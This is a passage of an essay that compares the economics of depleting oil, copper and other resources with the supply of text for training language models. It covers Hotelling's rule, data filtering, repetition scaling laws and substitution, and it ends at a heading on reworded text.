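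A price rise can increase extraction much faster when companies already know how to extract the material. Mercure and Salas (2012), in *On the global economic potentials and marginal costs of non-renewable resources*, put the price threshold for extracting Canadian tar sands at $85–95 a barrel. Activity grew rapidly when oil passed that level in 2007, stopped when the price dropped in 2008, and resumed in 2009. Shale companies also needed the high price to pay for years of learning how to extract the oil and gas.

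### Copper from poorer rock

The same process happened more slowly in copper mining. American copper ore contained roughly 2% copper early in the twentieth century and about 0.5% by the end. Miners had moved from narrow underground veins to huge open pits, where machines could dig up low-grade rock cheaply. They also adopted flotation, in which copper minerals stick to air bubbles and rise out of a mixture of water and crushed rock. World copper reserves more than tripled between 1950 and 2000, even as grades fell.

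As ore grades fall, copper becomes more expensive to produce unless technology improves. If a plant recovers 90% of the metal, a ton of copper takes 56 tons of ore at a grade of 2% and 222 tons at 0.5%. The mine has to blast, haul and grind all that rock, and the grinding alone uses a great deal of energy.

Better mining technology has sometimes done little more than offset poorer deposits. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, reviews a study of Canadian asbestos mines between 1953 and 1982. Better technology alone would have raised their productivity by 76%, about as much as in the textile industry, but it rose by only 13% because the ore was getting worse. In copper mining, technology seems to have kept up with poorer ore. According to Kirchner, copper was cheaper in 2024 than in 1900 after adjusting for inflation. But this depends on how inflation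 is measured. Two economists who corrected for standard indexes' tendency to overstate inflation found that the real price of copper rose between 1870 and 2000.

### Hotelling's rule

Economists had a theory of how the price of an exhaustible resource should behave, and it predicted something quite different from what happened. Harold Hotelling, an American economist and statistician, published it in 1931. Suppose the owner of a mine knows exactly how much it contains. The owner can sell a ton now and invest the profit at interest, or leave the ton in the ground and sell it later. If the profit per ton rises more slowly than the interest rate, every owner will want to sell now, which pushes today's price down. If it rises faster, they will all wait, which pushes today's price up. The market settles only when the two choices are equally good:

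p(t) − c = (p(0) − c)(1 + r)^t

Here p(t) is the price after t years, c is the cost of extracting a ton, which stays constant in the simplest version, and r is the interest rate. The left side is the net price, which economists also call scarcity rent. If oil sells for $60 and costs $20 to extract, the net price is $40. At 5% interest it doubles to about $80 in 14 years, so oil should then sell for about $100.

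Long-run commodity prices have risen much more slowly than the rule predicts. In *From boom to bust*, Jacks (2024) tracks 42 commodities and finds that their inflation-adjusted prices rose by 0.28% a year between 1900 and 2023, or 41% in total. Growth of 3% a year, a modest interest rate, would have multiplied them by about 38. The comparison is rough because the rule concerns net prices and the index includes crops, whose falling prices partly hide a rise in energy prices. But these complications are far too small to explain the gap.

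Studies of minerals alone have also failed to find a steady rise. In 1982 the economist Margaret Slade examined eleven metals and fuels from 1870 to 1978 and found that many prices had fallen until the 1960s and then risen. This fitted a version of the theory in which technology lowers prices at first but scarcity eventually raises them. With 13 more years of data, other researchers found no statistical basis for saying that prices had turned upwards. A 2006 study, which allowed for sudden breaks such as wars and depressions, found more downward trends than upward ones and no pattern common to all eleven.

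Market prices are only an indirect test because they also include extraction costs. More direct tests estimate the scarcity rent, and most of these have also had poor results. In the Canadian nickel industry, for example, the rent was no more than 5% of the metal's value. Livernois concludes that scarcity may have been the least important influence on mineral prices so far.

Hotelling's rule did much better with old-growth forests in the Pacific Northwest. The trees were centuries old, so the forests were effectively non-renewable, and logging companies' auction bids showed what standing timber was worth. The bids were consistent with the rule at a plausible interest rate of 8.6%, although prices varied so much that the test could not have detected a moderate departure from it. Buyers could see roughly how much timber was left, and their expectations probably changed little during the study,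 whereas mine owners keep revising theirs. When mine owners discover more of a mineral than they expected, the value of waiting falls, which lowers the price.

Technology also lowers the cost of extraction, sometimes enough to hide severe depletion. One study estimated that the cost of finding natural gas in the United States would have risen by 22% a year without new technology, but it rose by only 2.7%. Cartels and dominant producers distort prices further. Mercure and Salas add that a company could follow Hotelling's path only if it knew the size, quality and location of the whole resource and could foresee future prices.

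Hotelling may not have expected the rule to hold for mines. He devised it in 1924 for abstract assets, according to CNRS News' *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool*, an account of research on his drafts and letters. Over the next few years he added geological constraints, such as costs that rise as extraction proceeds, and the fuller model could generate bell-shaped production curves like those in the peak-oil debate.

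Livernois still defends the theory's basic logic, and argues that the price record does not contradict it once one allows for new technology and changing expectations. That is true, but with those allowances the theory fits almost any path of prices, so no one can use it to predict when a mineral will become scarce.

### Adelman's inventory

M. A. Adelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rejected Hotelling's starting assumption of a fixed stock. He compared the fixed stock to the luminiferous ether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light and studied for years before deciding they did not need it. Like the U.S. Geological Survey, Adelman saw reserves as a working inventory. Companies restock it by investing in wells for as long as a new barrel costs less to add than it is worth.

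The American record fits this description well. The United States had 13 billion barrels of proved reserves in 1930. Over the next sixty years it produced 130 billion barrels outside Alaska, and it still had about 17 billion barrels of reserves there at the end. Adelman stressed that these additions were "no gift of nature", since companies had paid for them. The market price of oil in the ground also counted against Hotelling. Under the simplest version of his theory, a barrel underground should be worth its full net price, because the owner loses nothing by waiting. By Adelman's figures, American companies bought reserves in 1984 for $6.94 a barrel, when the net price was $16.67.

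Adelman concluded that no mineral would ever run out, because people will stop extracting it when the cost exceeds what buyers will pay. Jevons had said the same about British coal but still expected serious trouble, so the disagreement is about cost. Adelman (1990), in *Mineral Depletion, with Special Reference to Petroleum*, argued that the worldwide cost of developing oil had been stable since 1955, so oil had not become scarcer. He described scarcity as a tug-of-war between diminishing returns and growing knowledge, in which knowledge had so far kept costs from rising.

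The energy analyst Steven Kopits thought diminishing returns had begun to dominate. In a talk reported by the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, he said the industry had spent $1.5 trillion between 1998 and 2005 and added 8.6 million barrels a day. Since then it had spent about $2.5 trillion on conventional oil, and production from those fields had fallen by 1 million barrels a day. Investment per barrel was rising by 11% a year while the price of oil stayed flat, and Kopits doubted that the major companies could sustain this.

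Prices since then fit Adelman's view better. Oil averaged $65 in 2025, slightly more than in mid-2005 in nominal terms but much less after adjusting for inflation. His case looks weaker if the comparison starts earlier. American oil sold for about $16 at the well in 1992, or roughly $37 in 2025 money. Oil in 2025 was therefore cheaper in real terms than when people were most worried about the peak, but considerably more expensive than when Adelman was writing.

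The later barrels also take more energy to extract. Steam injection burns fuel to heat the oil underground, and fracturing needs powerful pumps. A high enough price can cover the energy used to mine copper, but oil has a stricter limit when people want it as a source of energy. Once it takes a barrel's worth of energy to extract a barrel, no price makes extraction worthwhile. Shale has not come close to that limit, but some of the oil left in the ground would.

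Adelman's comparison of reserves to an inventory explains well how companies create them, but he went too far in calling the amount underground unimportant. Unlike a shopkeeper, who can reorder the same goods, an oil company has to replace its reserves from the deposits that remain. Norway's production halved after 2001 even though the country had capital, skill and high prices.

### What reserve growth required

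Shale oil and copper both had large poorer deposits, and geologists already knew about much of this material. The Bakken's oil was known for decades before companies could produce it profitably, and low-grade copper ore often surrounded the rich ore that miners were already digging. A modest fall in cost or rise in price could therefore add a lot to reserves, whereas the cod fishery had no comparable lower-grade supply to draw on.

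Someone also had to gain by extracting it. Adelman wrote that companies renew reserves only if they have enough incentive to invest, and for most minerals that incentive is the price. A temporary price rise may not be enough, because companies stop investing if they expect the price to fall back below their costs, as happened with the tar sands.

Even when prices rise sharply, reserves take time to grow. Fracturing took about six decades to go from the first commercial wells to a national boom. In the 1970s, Pratt and Brobst warned that a crash programme could not quickly turn poor copper ore into reserves. The International Energy Agency assumed that a large rise in oil recovery would take more than twenty years. If demand doubles several times while engineers are still learning, reserves can grow a great deal but too late to meet it.

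Finally, the new material has to do the same job as the old. Refined copper from half-per-cent ore is chemically identical to copper from a rich vein, so buyers have no reason to prefer one over the other. Most shale oil is light crude that refineries can turn into petrol and diesel. Natural gas liquids are a poorer match because, as Econbrowser pointed out, they cannot be made into petrol for cars.

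## Whether the usable stock of text grows in the same way

The usable stock of text has already grown once, much as copper and oil reserves do. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of Epoch AI's first forecast, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up before 2026, most likely in 2024. By 2024, the estimate had risen to 300 trillion tokens and the most likely date had moved to 2028, although nobody had found any new text.

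### Epoch AI's revision

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues assumed that good training data was about half curated text, such as books and scientific papers, and half scraped web pages, so the supply of books and papers limited their whole estimate. In 2023 the RefinedWeb paper showed that web text alone, carefully filtered and stripped of duplicates, could train better models than curated collections. Its dataset contained 5 trillion tokens extracted from Common Crawl. Because the web holds far more text than books and papers do, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied their estimate of good text by about 5. They multiplied it by a further 2 to 5 to allow for training on the same text several times.

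Together these factors raise 10 trillion tokens to 100–250 trillion. The published figure is a little higher because it comes from a new calculation based on Google's index.

Better filtering resembles flotation, which let miners recover copper from rock they had once left behind. Repeating text resembles a higher recovery factor, since developers get more out of text they already have. The 2022 forecast had a separate, larger stock of low-quality text, which the researchers expected to last until 2030–2050. The revision in effect moved part of that stock into the high-quality category, much as a known deposit of poor ore becomes a reserve when someone learns to process it.

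In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that developers might learn to extract good data from poor sources, and they called their own assumption of no major innovation unrealistic. But they did not include such improvements in their estimate of the stock. Their forecast of demand was much more accurate. By 2024 the largest datasets typically had around 10 trillion tokens, as much as the entire high-quality stock in the 2022 estimate, so the predicted exhaustion date would have been right if the estimate of the stock had been.

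The thirtyfold increase in the stock moved the date by only four years.

### Lower-grade text

For text, the cut-off grade depends on the cost of computation, since a model needs as many operations to train on a token of spam as on a token of an encyclopedia. A developer with little computing power should use it on the best pages, while one with plenty of computing power and too little text can also train on poorer pages.

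Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how far this goes. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest filter required only a couple of common English words and kept 50% of the sample. A reconstruction of the RefinedWeb recipe kept 13%, and the stricter DCLM-Baseline recipe kept 2%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often for many passes, to find the lowest loss each version could give if computation were not a limit.

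The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, however long training went on. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the filtered versions. Adding junk text also did little lasting harm to the larger models. When the researchers added web pages with the words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model usually ended up slightly better than without them. They suggest that a scrambled page about France still puts "France" near "Paris", which a large enough model can learn from.

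Plausible falsehoods should harm a model more than noise does, and Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn that error. But when they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

The larger the pool of text, the more passes a model needs before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. The researchers extrapolated to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, near the top of Epoch AI's range for the archive. They estimate that training on the whole archive would start to outperform training on the RefinedWeb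 selection at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite.

This is also about 20 times the computation that Villalobos and colleagues expect a training run to use when it reaches the limit of the text stock, around 2028. If both estimates are right, the worst pages will be worth using only after developers have used up the good ones and increased their computing budgets another twentyfold. Moderately poor pages should become useful earlier.

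The extrapolation is long, since 240 trillion tokens is 24,000 times the largest pool in the experiments. A small random sample also has fewer duplicates than the full archive. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), by another group, found less support for the idea that filters should loosen as computation grows. It varied the share of documents kept across model sizes and lengths of training, and found no clear trend in the best share.

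The evidence for loosening a filter is stronger when the alternative is to repeat a tiny selection many times. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ranked web documents with a quality classifier and mixed the best ones into ordinary web text. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens. The top 5% worked best in training runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, and the top 10% in longer ones. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. The best cut-off fell as training runs grew relative to the supply of good text, as it did in the copper example when processing became cheaper relative to the supply of good ore.

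### How much repetition adds

Epoch AI bases its allowance for repetition on experiments that Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues reported in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

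They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have been as useful:

effective data = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of extra passes after the first. R* is a constant that determines how quickly repeats lose value, and it was about 15 in the experiments. With four passes, R is 3 and e^(−3/15) is about 0.82, so the effective data is (1 + 15 × 0.18) × U, or about 3.7U.

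| Passes in total | Effective data, as a multiple of the distinct text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16.0 |

Four passes over the same text are therefore nearly as useful as an equal amount of fresh text. Going from 16 passes to 40 takes two and a half times the computation but increases the effective data by less than half. Further passes add almost nothing, because the effective data can never exceed 16 times U. Villalobos and colleagues took a range of 3 to 15 from this work but lowered the top to 5, because getting close to 15 would require an impractical number of passes. A factor of 5 takes between five and six passes under the formula.

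### When repetition does harm

In this formula, extra passes over the same text can stop helping but can never make the model worse. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times starts to overfit, meaning it memorises the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere, and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their own runs but left it out of the formula.

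Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added it. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law counts repeats as fresh text and then adds a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the standard formula for loss, and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per distinct token, because a larger model can memorise more. Beyond some point, a developer with a fixed amount of text should therefore use extra computation to train a larger model with fewer passes over the text.

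Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice by training two models, each with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. The first had 950 million parameters and was trained for seven passes through the data, the best choice under the 2023 law. The second had 2.2 billion parameters and was trained for three passes, the best choice under the most detailed version of the new law. The larger model did better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7 compared with 19.3.

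### Do larger models gain less from repetition?

The models in these experiments are much smaller than those that will approach the limits of the text stock, so it matters a great deal how the value of repeating text changes with model size.

Qin and colleagues' results suggest that repeating text helps larger models less. They kept the idea of effective data but let R* depend on the size of the model and on how much text it had per parameter. At 20 distinct tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that repeating a dataset endlessly is worth at most 8.5 times its size in new text for a model with 94 million parameters, and 4 times for one with 600 million. Extending the formula to a trillion parameters gives only 0.2. If that were right, repetition could add at most a fifth to the stock of text, and most of Epoch AI's allowance for it would disappear. But a trillion parameters is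 more than 1,600 times the size of the largest model they trained, so the figure only illustrates where the trend would lead.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, doubt that the trend exists. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes. They also trained each size on various amounts of fresh text, so they could find how much fresh text would give the same loss as a repeated run. By this measure, a repeat was worth more when the model had more training tokens per parameter, and model size made little difference.

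Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeats by working backwards from a fitted formula. Chai and Xiong point out that this magnifies small errors, because where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss corresponds to a large amount of text. They tried the method on their own runs and found no consistent trend. Chai and Xiong's direct measurements seem more trustworthy, though they come from models even smaller than Qin's.

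A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. After that the value fell, and the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one at about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter this comes to 5.5 passes. The first pass counts in full and the other 4.5 count half, so the text is worth about 3.3 times as much as a single pass. At 300 tokens per parameter the measured limit is about 10 passes, which makes the text worth about 5.5 times as much. These results fit Epoch AI's factor of 3 to 5 quite well. They also suggest that overtraining, which uses up text faster, lets developers repeat it more often.

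The same experiments help explain why earlier studies disagreed about model size. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed at about four. Developers who have used up the text stock are in the first situation, because their supply of distinct text is nearly fixed while their models keep growing. The allowance for repetition is therefore likely to shrink after the exhaustion date unless training methods improve.

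Developers also can't simply use a small model to find the right number of passes. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained models on a mixture in which 80% of the tokens came from a fixed pool of 100 million, and the rest from general web text. With Proof-Pile-2, one of their datasets, sixteen passes through the pool beat eight for a 50-million-parameter model, but eight did better in all twelve paired comparisons for a 520-million-parameter model. A developer who relied on the small model's result would have trained the larger one on twice as many tokens and got a worse result.

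### Can better training stretch the stock?

How much a model overfits depends partly on how it is trained. The usual remedy is weight decay, which pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at every step of training and so discourages the model from memorising individual texts. Lovelace and colleagues found that making weight decay ten times stronger than usual reduced their penalty for repetition by about 70%. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their limits on repetition may be too strict.

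The largest gain comes from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which studies how developers should train models with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. The researchers repeated the text, used larger models with stronger regularisation (methods such as weight decay), and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, with 200 million tokens, their baseline method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result this approach could reach. Running several models at once takes a lot of computing power, but a single model an eighth of the group's total size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit from combining models.

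Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, got a smaller improvement on top of strong weight decay. They trained models to predict the next token both from ordinary text and from a copy with some of the words hidden, which makes it harder to rely on a memorised sequence. In models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, but it required extra computation.

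A fivefold gain would match the one Epoch AI attributed to web filtering. But 200 million tokens is about 1/500,000 of the distinct, usable text on the indexed web. The researchers project that the improvement will persist with larger datasets, though nobody has checked this at anything like that scale. One also can't multiply this gain by the allowance for repetition, because the method already includes repeated passes.

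Developers can repeat scarce text the most times when they mix it with plenty of other text. Sedova and colleagues ran more than 2,000 experiments on models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main set, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with as much English as they needed. The best number of passes through the German reached 15 to 20, because the fresh English kept the models from overfitting. The researchers found similar patterns with French, Swahili and mathematics.

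This helps languages and specialist fields that have little text of their own. It does much less for the stock as a whole, because it works only while developers have plenty of fresh text for the rest of the mixture.

### What spending on data buys

High prices gave oil and copper companies a reason to enlarge their reserves, but most web text was free. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that the leading AI companies spent far more on computing than on data, and they expected the reverse if data became the bottleneck.

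Depue thinks spending is already moving in that direction. He estimates that AI companies pay outside data suppliers about $7 billion a year, excluding in-house work, and forecasts that total spending on data will pass $100 billion a year by 2030. These estimates are rough, and Depue expects the market to boom and wants a national effort to collect data. His figures also don't quite match. He calls growth of more than tenfold by 2030 reasonable, but a tenfold rise would bring payments to suppliers only to $70 billion. Reaching $100 billion would require those payments to grow about fourteenfold or companies to spend a lot in-house.

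Even if the figures are right, much of this money isn't spent on the kind of text that the exhaustion forecasts count. Depue writes that the market is moving from unskilled labelling to difficult work by specialists. Developers pay experts to write problems whose answers a computer can check, record how they do professional tasks, or build simulated workplaces where a model can practise. They use much of this material in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success.

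Epoch AI's calculation for ten million typists already showed that replacing the web this way would be expensive. At the same typing speed and $50 an hour, the whole $7 billion would buy 420 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the roughly 100 trillion distinct, usable tokens on the indexed web. With $100 billion, a developer could buy 6 trillion tokens, or 6% of that stock. Epoch AI expects the stock to grow by 0–10% each year for free, a range that includes this 6%.

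Some spending does add text. Depue mentions licences for private datasets and a project in which Anthropic scanned books, which are more like developing a known oil deposit. Higher prices may not always bring more private data to market, though, because selling data can expose a company to a loss that selling oil doesn't. One reader replied to Depue that companies with valuable data will refuse to hand it over, because an AI company could use it to sell their expertise to everyone else.

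### The four conditions for reserve growth

Oil and copper reserves grew because poorer material was plentiful, someone could gain by extracting it, engineers had time to learn how, and the product was as good as before. Text meets the first condition better than one might expect. If developers could use every token on the indexed web, and repetition multiplied their value by 5, the effective stock would be about 2,550 trillion tokens, or 8.5 times the present estimate. Geologists' estimates of known and undiscovered copper deposits come to only about five times current reserves.

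But 8.5 is an upper limit, and developers would get much less because poor pages are worth less than good ones. Filtering and repetition therefore cannot produce another thirtyfold increase from the same web pages. Growth on that scale would have to come from text outside the index or from training methods that let models learn more from each token.

Developers have a strong incentive to get more usable text because better models can earn them a great deal of money, but the price of text has little to do with it. The incentive was enough to make them improve how they filter and repeat text while most web text was still free. A higher price would do more to increase the supply from archives and private collections, whose owners can charge for access. It would do little for the public web, where the people who write most pages earn nothing when a developer finds a better use for them.

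Text does worst on the condition that there is enough time for the usable stock to grow. New methods have spread far faster than they did in the oil industry. The key results on filtering and repetition appeared in 2023, and Epoch AI had raised its estimate by the middle of 2024. But demand for text has also grown far faster than demand for copper did. If the crossover for unfiltered text is at 10^30 operations, this poorest grade of text will become useful only after developers need it.

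Refined copper is the same whatever ore it came from, but the value of a repeated or low-quality token depends on the model. A second pass over the same text is almost as good as new text, but a twentieth usually isn't. Chai and Xiong also found that computer code loses its value with repetition faster than prose does. Still, loss seems to be a fair guide to how useful a model is, whatever mix of text it trained on. Qin and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on tests of reading and reasoning, whether they had trained on fresh, repeated or reworded text.

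The work that developers buy from experts might make a model much better at accounting, but it would hardly change the date when a training run needs all the public text.

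## Substitution for resources and for human text

A developer that pays accountants to write training problems wants the text only to make a model good at accounting. If it can get such a model without more human text, running out of text matters less. Economists call this substitution, which means meeting the same need with a different input. In the 1970s several of them worked out how good a substitute has to be for an economy to outlast a finite resource.

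### How good a substitute has to be

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers swap one input for another when relative prices change. Suppose oil becomes 1% more expensive relative to machinery. If producers then use 2% more machinery per barrel of oil, the elasticity is 2. If they need the two in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs one driver per bus, the elasticity is zero.

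Solow (1973), in *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, and Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, in a 1974 paper, studied economies that replace a dwindling resource with capital, meaning machinery, buildings and other things people make. They found that output can outlast a finite input only if other inputs replace it well enough. Neumayer (2000), in *Scarce or Abundant?*, surveys this work and gives the usual equation:

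F = [αK^((σ−1)/σ) + βR^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α − β)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is yearly output, K is capital, R is yearly resource use, and σ is the elasticity. The constants α and β reflect how much capital and the resource matter to production. Labour stays fixed.

If the elasticity is below 1, output per ton of the resource has a limit, however much machinery the economy has. With an elasticity of 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, the limit is 5 units of output per ton. A finite stock then yields a finite total, and output must eventually fall to zero. If the elasticity is above 1, output can continue without the resource. Neumayer dismisses that case because nobody can make goods out of nothing.

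When the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the equation simplifies to F = K^α × R^β, where K is capital and R is resource use, and the economy can survive if α is larger than β. Consider an economy that adds the same amount of capital every year and uses just enough of the resource to keep output constant. If α equals β, yearly use falls to 1/2, 1/3 and then 1/4 of its first-year level, and the total eventually exceeds any finite stock. If α is twice β, yearly use falls to 1/4, 1/9 and then 1/16, and the total approaches a limit of about 1.64 times the first year's use. Economists at the time thought capital's share of income might be four times the resource's share, which would easily meet the condition.

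Neumayer doubts that this settles much. Some studies find that firms use more machinery when energy becomes expensive, which suggests that capital can substitute for energy, but others find that they use less. A high elasticity today could also drop once the resource is nearly gone. Machinery itself contains metal and takes energy to build, and when the equation accounts for this, capital cannot replace the resource indefinitely, even with an elasticity of 1.

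The standard formula for a model's loss has a similar structure, with parameters and tokens as the two inputs. If both exponents are about 0.3, which is close to the fitted values, the elasticity of substitution between parameters and tokens is 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.77. Because this is below 1, a larger model can make up for only a limited amount of missing text. Training does not use text up, so the model would stop improving rather than get worse. To improve it further, a developer needs a substitute for text.

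### Backstop technologies

Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, described how such a substitute, called a backstop technology, affects prices. A backstop costs more than the resource it replaces but is practically inexhaustible. Nordhaus expected the backstop for energy to be nuclear power, from fusion or from breeder reactors, which produce fuel as they run.

In the simplest example, oil costs nothing to extract and demand is the same every year. The oil lasts T years, after which everyone switches to the backstop, at a cost of B per unit. Under Hotelling's rule the price of oil rises at the rate of interest, r, until then, so today's price is

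p = B × e^(−rT)

If a substitute for oil (the "backstop") is available at $100, the interest rate is 5% and there is enough oil for 30 years, today's oil price is about $22. The price rises to $100 in year 30 and stays there, because nobody will pay more for oil than for the substitute. Running out of oil makes energy expensive but does not cause a shortage. If there is enough oil for 60 years, today's price is only $5.

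If the calculation includes extraction costs, a resource's price can stay almost flat for years and then rise steeply. In Nordhaus's example, the interest rate is 10% and scarcity accounts for 5% of the initial price. The price rises by 8% in the first decade, 19% in the second, 41% in the third and 76% in the fourth. A low, stable price is therefore weak evidence that the switch to a substitute is far off.

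Predicting which backstop will appear, or when, is harder than believing that one will. In *Backstop technology*, Verbruggen finds the concept inspiring but calls the choice of nuclear power as the backstop unfounded. Neumayer reports that many studies from the early 1970s overestimated the world's nuclear power use in the mid-1990s by a factor of six. Sunlight is a better candidate because it supplies about a thousand times as much energy as people use, but in 2000 experts still disagreed about whether solar technology could capture enough of it at a reasonable cost.

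### Whale oil and kerosene

Americans in the early nineteenth century burned whale oil in lamps and made fine candles from spermaceti, a wax from the heads of sperm whales. In the popular account, whalers ran short of whales, and the rising price of oil led people to drill for petroleum. Penn State's *Running Out of Whales* gives this account, with the price rising from $7 to $23 a gallon in modern money before the first modern oil well, the Drake Well, was drilled in 1859.

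Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Natural Resources*, dispute that sperm whales were running out. They estimate that whalers of all nations killed about 236,000 between 1805 and 1900, out of an original population of around two million. That is between 8% and 18%, allowing for the uncertainty in both numbers. Gizmodo's *1846 the year we hit peak sperm whale oil* cites the same 236,000 as evidence of intense overhunting, but doesn't compare it with the whale population.

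Whale oil already had substitutes before petroleum. *Product Markets* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997) describes four: lamp oil made from lard, hard candles made from a by-product of that oil, gas made from coal, and camphene, a turpentine fuel that burned brightly but sometimes exploded. Whaling's share of the combined value of whale products and their competitors fell from 35% in 1850 to 12% in 1860, before refined petroleum had any real market. Demand for light and lubrication was growing so fast that whaling could hardly have met it anyway.

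Kerosene then undercut its competitors on price. According to Gizmodo, the geologist Abraham Gesner worked out how to distil it in 1849. After 1859 refiners could make it from crude oil, which came cheaply from shallow wells, while a whaling ship needed provisions for a voyage of several years (Financial History, 2021). The table shows average wholesale prices in Philadelphia, in cents per gallon, from Davis and colleagues.

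| | 1860s | 1870s | 1880s | 1890s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm oil | 265 | 163 | 102 | 52 |
| Other whale oil | 106 | 75 | 58 | 51 |
| Refined petroleum | 55 | 19 | 8 | 6.5 |

Petroleum replaced sperm oil first in lighting. In the 1880s, people still bought sperm oil at more than twelve times the price of petroleum because it was an excellent lubricant for light, fast machinery. A substitute replaces a material one use at a time, and the limit it can put on the material's price differs by use.

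Petroleum was no substitute for baleen, the flexible plates in the mouths of some whales. Manufacturers used baleen in corsets, and its price rose from 12 cents a pound in 1823 to $3.12 in 1887. By 1900 it brought in 59% of the whaling industry's revenue. Whalers hunted bowhead whales in the western Arctic partly for their baleen, and the population fell from about 30,000 to 3,000 by 1915. Gizmodo's claim that kerosene saved the whales is wrong about bowheads, and twentieth-century whalers killed far more sperm whales than their predecessors had.

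### Nitrogen, phosphorus and metals

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the wheat-eating countries were running out of land for wheat. He calculated that what remained would meet the growth in demand only until 1931. Farmers could grow more wheat per acre with nitrogen fertiliser, but the main mineral source was sodium nitrate from the deserts of Chile, and those deposits could not supply enough for long.

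Air is 78% nitrogen. Its atoms are bound together in pairs so tightly that plants cannot use them, and Crookes urged chemists to find a way of separating them. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a practical method, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen over a catalyst at high temperature and pressure:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The Haber–Bosch process produces ammonia, which manufacturers use to make fertiliser. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, scaled up the process for industrial use, and the first plant opened in 1913. Chile's nitrate trade collapsed between the world wars, though plenty of nitrate was still in the ground. Nitrogen from the process now helps grow food for roughly half the world's people.

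The process does not explain why Crookes's date was wrong. The world had a glut of wheat in 1931, yet farmers did not use synthetic fertiliser on a large scale until after the Second World War. In the meantime they had planted much more land than Crookes thought available. Chemists did solve the problem he described, but before most farmers needed the solution.

Phosphorus has no such solution. Crops cannot grow without it, because it is part of DNA and of the molecules that carry energy within cells. The air contains practically none. Farmers can waste less and recover some from manure and sewage, since use does not destroy the element. The forecast of peak phosphorus lost its basis because geologists raised their estimates of reserves, not because anyone found a replacement. Nothing replaces nitrogen in a plant either, but Haber and Bosch found a second, far larger source of it.

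Many metals are hard to replace too. *On the materials basis of modern society* (Graedel et al., 2015) rated the best available substitute for each main use of 62 metals. For a dozen metals, the substitutes in the main uses were inadequate or did not exist, and none of the 62 had an excellent substitute in every major use. Steelmakers, for example, rely on manganese to remove oxygen and sulphur, and no other element does this as well at an acceptable cost. Graedel and colleagues concluded that higher prices would often fail to make manufacturers switch, because designers had already chosen each metal for properties that the alternatives lack and would have to redesign the product instead.

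The successful substitutes met two conditions. People could get what they needed, light or usable nitrogen, without the old material, and manufacturers could make the substitute without it. Phosphorus and manganese fail the first condition. The New York Gas Company failed to meet the second when it spent a year making its gas from whale oil. It gave up because running the plant cost as much as building it, but even a cheap version of the method would not have eased a shortage of whales. Gas reduced demand for whale oil only after companies switched to coal, helped by an 1846 cut in the tariff on British cannel coal from $1.75 to $0.40 a ton.

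### Reworded text

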